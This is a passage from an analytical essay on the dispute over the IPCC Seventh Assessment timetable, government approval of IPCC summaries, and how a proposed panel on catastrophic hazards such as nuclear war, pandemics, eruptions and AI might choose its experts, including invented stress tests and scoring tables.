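| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
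| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |

All four options would deliver the report on physical science by May 2028, so the dispute is about the other two reports, which cover the harm countries face and what they could do to cut emissions.

The alliance of small island states, the least developed countries and many developed countries want all three reports in 2028. Basu (2026) reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. Option 3 has the same dates as a schedule that Skea based on submissions from Saudi Arabia and India, and Russia called that schedule "ideal". Antigua and Barbuda had instead asked for every report to be finished by April 2028.

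### The case for each timetable

Governments that want the later dates say ministries and scientists in developing countries need more time to review drafts, especially when review periods for different reports overlap. They also want a later cut-off date for the research authors may cite. Patricia Nying'uro, who runs Kenya's focal point, said the faster schedule left developing countries too little time to do research and publish it. Saudi Arabia and Russia add that the IPCC does not exist to serve the stocktake.

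The other side answers that late reports would be much less useful. The Netherlands told the Bangkok session that missing the stocktake would "significantly lower the policy relevance" of the assessment. Varadhan (2026), in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*, writes that countries might, for example, plan the next phase of climate action without an agreed view on how far some warming can be reversed. The co-chairs said the reviews overlapped deliberately so that experts could compare two drafts. Skea pointed out that the IPCC's rules call for coordination with related international meetings where possible.

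Both sides have exaggerated in arguing over whether the 2028 schedule is rushed. Luxembourg said in Hangzhou that the schedule was not rushed compared with the Fifth Assessment, which it considered the proper comparison. But the Fifth Assessment took 72 months from the start of the cycle to the last working group report, and option 1 would take 62. Bomzan calls the 2028 schedule's span of less than three years from author selection "unprecedented". But the entire First Assessment took 21 months, although its authors had far less research to read. Option 1 would take one month longer than the Fourth Assessment, and option 3 would take as long as the Fifth.

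Some observers think the objectors are stalling. France complained of "attempts to arbitrarily slow down" publication, and Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia told Carbon Brief that similar countries had slowed or blocked UN negotiations on cutting emissions. Kari de Pryck, a University of Geneva researcher, also sees obstruction but thinks some comments about inclusion are legitimate.

De Pryck's view fits the evidence best. The least developed countries have some of the smallest ministries and still want the reports in 2028, so it is hard to claim that poor countries as a group need the delay. But some poor countries do struggle to take part. Before the suspended session resumed online in December 2026, more than 30 African countries warned the secretariat about unreliable electricity and internet connections. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries managed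 to take part.

### After Addis Ababa

New Vision's *Scientists urge end to impasse over UN climate reports* (2026) reports that governments at the November climate summit in Turkey failed to agree on a text that covered the IPCC timetable, among other things. By then the dispute had also spread to the budget. Some countries objected to budget proposals because the rival schedules begin to diverge during 2027, so money for a particular authors' meeting can favour one schedule over another. Without a budget by the end of December, the secretariat could not have spent even the money it had.

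Governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027 early on 4 December and put off talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. Skea called the deal a "severe compromise". The IPCC was more positive in its press release, saying that work on all the planned reports could continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, calling the release "optimistic" and even "misleading".

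In April 2026 Skea said that publishing everything in 2028 would require a decision before the end of the year. By that standard, the deferral to March probably rules out options 1 and 4. But drafting has continued on roughly the faster schedule, so a quick agreement in Singapore might still make them feasible.

Even option 1 would leave the stocktake little time to use the reports. Its technical phase runs from June 2027 to June 2028, so only the physical science report would arrive before it ends. The other two could inform only the political negotiations that follow. Matti Goldberg, a former official of the UN climate secretariat, thinks the reports should be available now, as the stocktake starts to collect information.

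This delay comes from the rule that member governments must all agree on the dates. Choosing the authors caused none of it, since the Bureaus picked them in under six months, between the third failed meeting and the fourth, and the authors have been drafting ever since. A panel could drop the rule and still let governments nominate its experts.

### Approving a summary line by line

Governments also have to agree on the wording of each Summary for Policymakers. At an approval session, delegates go through it sentence by sentence, proposing changes until nobody objects. Chapter authors attend and can resist wording that their chapters do not support. Governments accept the chapters as a whole and do not edit them.

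The procedure gives governments more power to leave material out of the summary than to change the science in it. When they reviewed the summary on limiting climate change in Berlin in 2014, for example, they removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. The charts stayed in the full report, where far fewer ministers would see them.

In return, governments find the text harder to disown. If India's delegates have agreed to a sentence about coal, its negotiators cannot easily tell the next climate summit that foreign scientists made it up. Goldberg expects that publishing the reports and their summaries in 2028 would put countries under "much higher pressure" to promise more at the stocktake. A government that expects this pressure and does not want to promise more has a reason to want them published later.

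Approval also makes an assessment harder to schedule. Each of the three reports needs its own session, and governments need time beforehand to study the draft. One of Saudi Arabia's stated objections to the faster timetable was that it crowded these sessions together.

### What governments do with the findings

Carbon Brief reports that the IPCC's Fifth Assessment helped inform the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Bill Hare, who heads the research group Climate Analytics, called the Sixth Assessment a "critical element" of the first global stocktake. He said IPCC authors and co-chairs joined the workshops and challenged countries' arguments in person. Hare has a reason to stress the reports' importance because he wants the next ones ready for 2028, but his account of how governments used the last ones is specific.

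Governments argued over the timetable through six meetings, which is further evidence that they do not mean to ignore the reports. Hughes (2024), in *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC*, likewise connects the divisions with the growing influence of climate science on international policy. But a report can influence governments that disagree with it. A government may want a report delayed because it expects other countries to use it.

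UNSCEAR's findings reach governments routinely but less visibly, through a chain of radiation bodies that ends with national rules for hospitals and power plants. However, regulators also follow the advice of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, a charity in the middle of that chain that elects its own members. The use of UNSCEAR's findings is therefore not evidence that it is influential because states choose its scientists.

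Academy and commission reports have a mixed record. The IPCC adopted much of the academies' advice in 2010, but governments acted on the pandemic panel's treaty proposal late and incompletely. The AI panel is too new to judge, since governments have so far done little more than hear its preliminary findings.

### Do governments heed panels they help to choose?

The IPCC and UNSCEAR both fit the claim, which seems plausible. But they differ from most other panels in several ways, so a comparison has to cover more than how experts are nominated.

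| Body | Governments' part in choosing people | Do governments approve the text? | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Nominate authors | Yes, the summaries | Used the reports in the Paris talks and the first stocktake |
| UNSCEAR | Each fills its own seat | Through their delegates | Encouraged safety standards based on its findings |
| Ozone treaty's technical panel | Nominate and jointly appoint members | No | Phased out CFCs quickly; kept exemptions for methyl bromide |
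| 2010 academy review | None | No | Adopted much of it; refused an elected executive director |
| Pandemic panel | Could suggest names | No | Adopted a treaty late, without its annex |
| Commission on radio waves (ICNIRP) | None | No | More than 100 countries adopted its guidelines |

The commission on radio waves is the clearest exception, because its guidelines spread widely although governments had no part in choosing its members. Regulators needed a numerical limit on exposure, and the commission supplied one. In the first climate stocktake, governments also did not insist on authors they had nominated. They submitted evidence from the International Energy Agency and the charity Oxfam alongside the IPCC's reports, though they may have picked whatever supported their case.

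A government may help choose the experts and still not welcome the result. Saudi Arabia nominated a chapter leader for the Seventh Assessment but still wants two of the assessment's three reports to appear after the stocktake. The United States nominated IPCC authors for decades and then announced that it was leaving. A record share of the new authors work in the global south, which should have eased the old complaint that the IPCC belongs to rich countries, but governments have never taken longer to agree on a timetable. Perhaps the argument would have been worse with fewer southern authors, but there is no comparable panel against which to test this.

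The ozone treaty comes closest to a controlled comparison. The same panel covered both CFCs and methyl bromide under the same nomination rules, but governments acted much faster on CFCs. The economics of replacing each chemical therefore probably mattered more than who nominated the engineers. The panel's influence on CFCs also suggests that governments can heed a report without approving its wording.

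There is much less evidence on the separate effect of approval. A fair test would need a panel whose text governments approve but whose experts they played no part in choosing, and there seems to be no well-documented example. There also seems to be no study of whether countries with more IPCC authors make more use of its reports. The results of such a study would be hard to interpret, since a government that already cares about climate science is likely to nominate more people.

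The Seventh Assessment could at least help test whether timing affects how much governments use a report. If governments settle on option 3, the report on limiting climate change will miss the second stocktake, whereas its predecessor was ready for the first. Nomination, approval and subject would be much the same. Researchers could then count how often governments cite IPCC findings on cutting emissions in each stocktake, and see what they use instead. The comparison would be imperfect because politics will have changed between 2023 and 2028, but it would hold more constant than any comparison now available.

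## Which arrangement would suit a panel on all catastrophic hazards?

A cross-hazard panel would need volcanologists, virologists and weapons scientists, and nobody has yet set one up. Researchers have published a design for such a panel, as well as designs for separate panels on AI, pandemics and drug-resistant infections. The designs differ most in how much say governments have in choosing the experts.

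### Who picks the members in the published proposals

Bressler and Alstott would let governments elect the people who pick the experts for a panel on global catastrophic risks. Each country would send one delegate to serve as both diplomat and scientist. The delegates would elect a chair, three vice-chairs and a five-person board for each working group, with at least two board members from developing countries and two from developed ones. For every report, the board would choose two team leaders, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. If the report covered a single hazard, one leader would be a natural scientist or technical expert and the other a social scientist. The leaders would recruit the authors with the board's consent and without nominations from governments.

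They would, however, vote on each line of a report's summary, and a line would need the endorsement of 90% of delegates. If all 193 UN members voted, 20 could block a line. Unlike at the IPCC, one government could not hold up the panel alone, but a military alliance such as NATO, with 32 members, could.

Morse and colleagues proposed that a council of 40 states approve the UN AI panel's experts. Each region would have three or four guaranteed places on the council, and the leading AI countries would normally always have a seat. The expert committee would have 15 to 20 members, both specialists and generalists, and would appoint the working groups itself. Regional balance would apply across the four working groups together rather than within each one, which is sensible where few people know a subject. If a panel on all catastrophic hazards had a similar council, the nuclear-armed states would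 normally always have a seat too, and would help choose the experts who assess their weapons.

*Pathways to an Intergovernmental Panel on Pandemics* (Carlson, Trisos and colleagues, 2025) looks to the IPCC and the biodiversity panel, where governments nominate most of the authors. It calls government involvement a "double-edged sword" because it gives reports weight in negotiations, but political conflict, discrimination and unequal resources can affect who gets nominated. Nominations from other bodies partly correct for this. The paper also suggests paying part of the salaries of contributors from poorer countries, because years of unpaid work keep many of them out.

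The longest argument about governments' role concerns the planned panel on drug-resistant infections. In *Intergovernmental or fully independent?*, Ruckert, Hoffman and colleagues (2025) sketched two versions. Governments would pay for an intergovernmental panel, but its secretariat would ideally choose the experts. A fully independent panel would rely on other funders or a few willing countries and could start without a global agreement, though governments might then ignore it. For both versions, they wanted governments, academics, civil society and industry all to nominate people, with thorough vetting afterwards.

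The four international organisations responsible for the panel first proposed leaving decisions to a plenary of governments. *Contribution to the zero draft of the IPEA founding document*, from ESCMID, a European society of infection specialists, objected that the UN had asked for an independent panel. In November 2025 the organisations replaced the plenary with a committee of 30 experts, who would be chosen through an open, merit-based process and serve as individuals. Governments could request topics and observe meetings. *Proposals for improving the Draft 1 of the Founding document*, a joint statement by organisations and individuals, welcomed the change but considered the structure insufficient.

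Global Strategy Lab and ESCMID (2025) then warned that a panel with so little government involvement might lack legitimacy and relevance, although ESCMID had earlier complained of too much. The two complaints are compatible if one wants scientists to decide and governments to take part in some other way, which is roughly what ReAct called for in *Shaping the future of AMR evidence based action* (2025). In September 2026, United Nations University's *The Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026) still discussed how the panel could balance independence with policy relevance.

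The panel is also late. South Centre's *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance (IPEA)* (2025) gave the planned launch date as 10 December 2025. Eleven months after that date, Global Strategy Lab's *Help shape the future of global AMR evidence and policy!* (2026) still gave it as "later this year". Governments asked for the panel in September 2024, so it has taken more than two years to set up, even with one subject and broad political support. A panel covering five subjects is unlikely to be quicker.

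### What each model offers here

Academies and scientific unions can judge experts in fields that most ministries never deal with, such as very large volcanic eruptions. They also have less at stake in a panel's findings than governments do. Every nuclear-armed state has an interest in what a panel says about nuclear war, and the states with leading AI companies have an interest in what it says about AI. Since events will seldom reveal that an expert was a bad choice, it matters more that the people choosing can follow a scientific argument.

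State delegations can bring rival powers onto the same panel. UNSCEAR did this in the 1950s, when it seated American and Soviet scientists together while both countries were testing nuclear weapons. A state that fills its own seat doesn't have to worry that its rivals will choose who speaks for it. France, Russia and Britain voted against the UN's study of nuclear war, but they might take part in a body where each held a seat. For some hazards, the few governments that hold the information are also the only ones able to act, and delegates can report findings directly to them.

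Government nomination keeps part of this benefit without guaranteeing any state a seat. A ministry can release and clear a scientist from a weapons laboratory, and a committee of scientists can still turn down a weak candidate. The difficulty is finding the right ministry. According to Hughes and colleagues, most IPCC focal points work in environment or climate departments or weather offices, and the choice of a panel's parent body affects which department is chosen. An environment ministry asked for experts on nuclear war, viruses and AI would know some climate scientists but few of the other experts. Each government would need a focal point in the prime minister's or president's office, or a separate one for each hazard.

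### An invented panel with 40 seats

Suppose a panel has seven seats for each of five hazards: nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change, large eruptions and advanced AI. Five more seats go to generalists, who study how one disaster leads to another and which effects, such as failed harvests, several disasters share. Edwards and Goh found that the UN's International Resource Panel similarly wanted more generalists to link its specialist groups.

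Under government nomination, 120 governments nominate 600 people, and an elected bureau of scientists selects 40 of them. The nominees are 250 climate scientists, 190 pandemic specialists, 80 AI specialists, 50 nuclear weapons specialists and 30 volcanic eruption specialists. The bureau can fill the seats for every hazard, but it has 36 nominees for each climate seat and only about four for each eruption seat. Most of the 50 nuclear nominees work for defence or foreign ministries.

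Under state delegation, 40 states hold one seat each and choose separately. Suppose that each has a 35% chance of sending a climate scientist, 30% a pandemic specialist, 15% a nuclear expert, 15% an AI expert and 5% a volcanologist. On average, the panel would have 14 climate scientists, 12 pandemic specialists, 6 nuclear experts, 6 AI experts and 2 volcanologists, with no generalists. The chance of having no volcanologist is 0.95^40, or about 13%, and the chance of having at most one is 40%. Delegations of five, about the size of UNSCEAR's, would mostly solve this, but the panel would then have 200 people at its meetings.

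Academies and unions easily fill the climate, pandemic and eruption seats. For nuclear war they find physicists, atmospheric scientists and crop researchers, and perhaps one retired weapons designer. Their AI experts are all professors, and none has worked on the newest commercial models. An open call would reach more company engineers, and two well-connected chairs could recruit retired officials quickly. But under both methods, a few people chosen by neither governments nor academies would decide the balance of the whole panel. The mixed design therefore uses open applications for only some of the seats.

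That design gives 16 seats to nominees of academies and unions, 12 to nominees of governments and 12 to people who apply for themselves.

| Subject | Academies and unions | Governments | Open applicants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Pandemics | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Extreme climate change | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Large eruptions | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Advanced AI | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
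| Generalists | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 16 | 12 | 12 | 40 |

Governments get most of the nuclear seats because they control access to weapons scientists. Open applicants get the largest share of the AI seats because much of the expertise is in companies. Every group has at least one member from each route, so no nominator can supply a whole group.

A committee of nine makes the final choice for all 40 seats. Governments elect four of its members, the academies' joint bodies choose four, and those eight agree on a chair. A candidate needs five votes, so neither the governments' four members nor the academies' four can seat or block anyone on their own. Candidates must choose one nomination route, because nominations through both would make each route's share unclear, as they can at the biodiversity panel.

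### Four stress tests

The first test is what happens if a nuclear-armed state with several leading AI companies withdraws halfway through a report. Under state delegation, its seat becomes vacant at once and the panel loses any data the state had promised. Under government nomination, its scientists can stay because they serve in a personal capacity. They would need another nominator at the next selection, a role American universities were able to fill when their government stopped nominating IPCC authors. Academy nomination continues as before unless the government puts pressure on its own academy. The mixed panel can still recruit the country's scientists by two routes, but it may lose some of the government employees in its nuclear group and needs a reserve list from other states. Academies do best on this test and delegations worst, though no model can make the departing government read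 the report.

Next, suppose that three of the people who know most about nuclear weapons hold security clearances. They can serve only if their governments release them, which favours state delegation and government nomination over academies. The mixed panel has four nuclear seats for government nominees, each from a different state, and three nuclear experts chosen by the other routes who can question them. It therefore does slightly better than government nomination, under which all seven nuclear experts might come from weapons programmes. Under every arrangement, the rest of the panel cannot see the secret files.

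The third test is an enormous eruption in Indonesia. The UN asks how far harvests could fall and which countries will run short of food, and it wants advice within three weeks. The members are already in place under every model, so the speed of the answer depends mainly on who has to approve it. Under Bressler and Alstott's rules, delegates would have a month just to vote on whether to begin a report. Morse and her co-authors would let the chair of a working group decide to write one, and the group could publish a preliminary draft as soon as its members agreed.

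Carlson and colleagues point to the workshop reports of the climate and biodiversity panels, which come out faster because their scope is narrower and governments do not approve their summaries. The hypothetical panel could copy this by letting its seven eruption experts and five generalists publish a short note under their own names. This approach would work equally well with academy nomination, government nomination or the mixed design, provided governments accepted the rule beforehand. It would work less well with the panel of delegates, which may have nobody who studies eruptions and some of whose members would wait for instructions from home.

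Finally, suppose an AI company tries to place its employees on the panel. Under state delegation, it has to persuade only one ministry, and a company with offices in ten countries can try ten. Under government nomination, a friendly ministry can nominate an employee, but the panel's bureau can refuse. Selection by academies would be the hardest route for the company because academies seldom nominate company staff, but the panel would also know less about the company's models.

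The mixed design gives the company three routes onto the panel, so it needs one limit that covers them all. Morse and her co-authors allowed up to three experts with industry ties in a working group of 15 to 20, which is proportionally about one in a group of seven. The invented panel therefore accepts at most one current company employee per group, by any route, and never as the group's leader. Morse and her co-authors would have barred current company employees from the main expert committee but admitted former ones. Under that rule an engineer could resign and apply a month later, so the invented panel also requires two years away from the company. With these rules the mixed design does nearly as well as academy nomination.

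Membership rules cannot stop a company from later influencing a panel through governments. Hughes and colleagues report that in 1995 an American industry group, the Global Climate Coalition, was in contact with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations during an IPCC approval session, apparently to delay it. The IPCC then restricted outside organisations' right to intervene. A panel whose summaries governments approve would need a similar restriction, whoever nominated its experts.

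### How the ranking depends on the reader

The scores below are judgements on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). The independence scores are based mainly on the industry test, the expertise scores on the clearance test, and the speed scores on the eruption. The scores for political uptake are close together because there is little evidence that governments heed a panel more when they nominate its experts.

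| | Academies | Delegations | Government nomination | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Expertise | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Political uptake | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Total, equal weights | 13 | 9 | 13 | 14 |
| Total, independence counted three times | 23 | 11 | 19 | 22 |
| Total, uptake counted three times | 17 | 17 | 21 | 20 |

The mixed design ranks first if all four criteria count equally. Government nomination ties with it if uptake counts double, and ranks first if uptake counts for more than that. Academies likewise rank above the mixed design if independence counts more than double. Having governments nominate the whole panel would therefore suit a reader who cares much more about uptake than independence.

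Delegations never score higher overall than government nomination, because the two have the same score for uptake and delegations do worse on every other criterion. Someone who thinks nuclear-armed states would listen only to a body in which they held seats might raise the delegations' uptake score to 5. Even then, uptake would have to count more than four times as much as each of the other criteria for delegations to score higher.

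The mixed design leads narrowly because of its extra point for expertise. It could lose that point if the nine selectors spent months bargaining, or if members treated one another as representatives of rival camps. With a score of 3 for expertise, the mixed design would never beat the better of academies and government nomination, however the reader weighted independence and uptake. The uptake scores are also open to dispute. If the choice of nominator made no difference to uptake and every model scored 3, academies and the mixed design would tie at 14.

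### One panel or several?

Many specialists would object that a separate panel for each hazard would do better work. Seven people cannot cover pandemics in the depth that a dedicated panel could, and a health ministry knows how to use a report on viruses. Separate panels would also keep a dispute over one hazard from disrupting work on the others. The United States opposed the UN's AI panel but might not object to one on eruptions, and a nuclear-armed state that left a joint panel over its nuclear chapter would abandon the work on pandemics as well. Politicians who dislike international bodies could also attack the work on every hazard at once if a single prominent panel did it all. The IPCC, the AI panel and the panel on nuclear war already exist, so governments could create panels only for the remaining hazards.

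Bressler and Alstott's main reply is that specialist panels do not compare hazards or study how they interact. Five reports that measure risk in five different ways would not help a government decide whether to spend money on vaccine factories or food reserves. Separate panels on nuclear war and very large eruptions would also need many of the same experts on harvests and the food trade, because both events could put material high into the atmosphere that dims sunlight and damages crops. Hazards that attract less attention might never get a panel. Powerful ministries and a large research community work on pandemics, but few politicians have a reason to sponsor a panel on eruptions.

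Cost is another reason to prefer one panel. Carlson and his co-authors put the budgets of the climate and biodiversity panels at about $7 million a year each, so five panels of that size would need about $35 million a year. They would probably ask many of the same donors for money, and Edwards and Goh found that every panel they studied that was more than five years old acknowledged money problems. New panels also take time to set up. Carlson and his co-authors warn that a pandemics panel that copied the IPCC's process might not publish its first report until the late 2030s.

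The objection about depth is valid, and governments would gain little from a second full assessment of climate change. The reply is right about comparisons, but no cross-hazard panel has existed, so nobody knows whether governments would use them. A smaller body could test this for less money. Each specialist panel would elect two of its members to it, and the mixed selection committee would choose two people for any hazard without a panel, plus ten generalists. These 20 people would compare the specialists' findings without reassessing each hazard, point out where two panels used incompatible assumptions, and study chains of events that no specialist panel covers.
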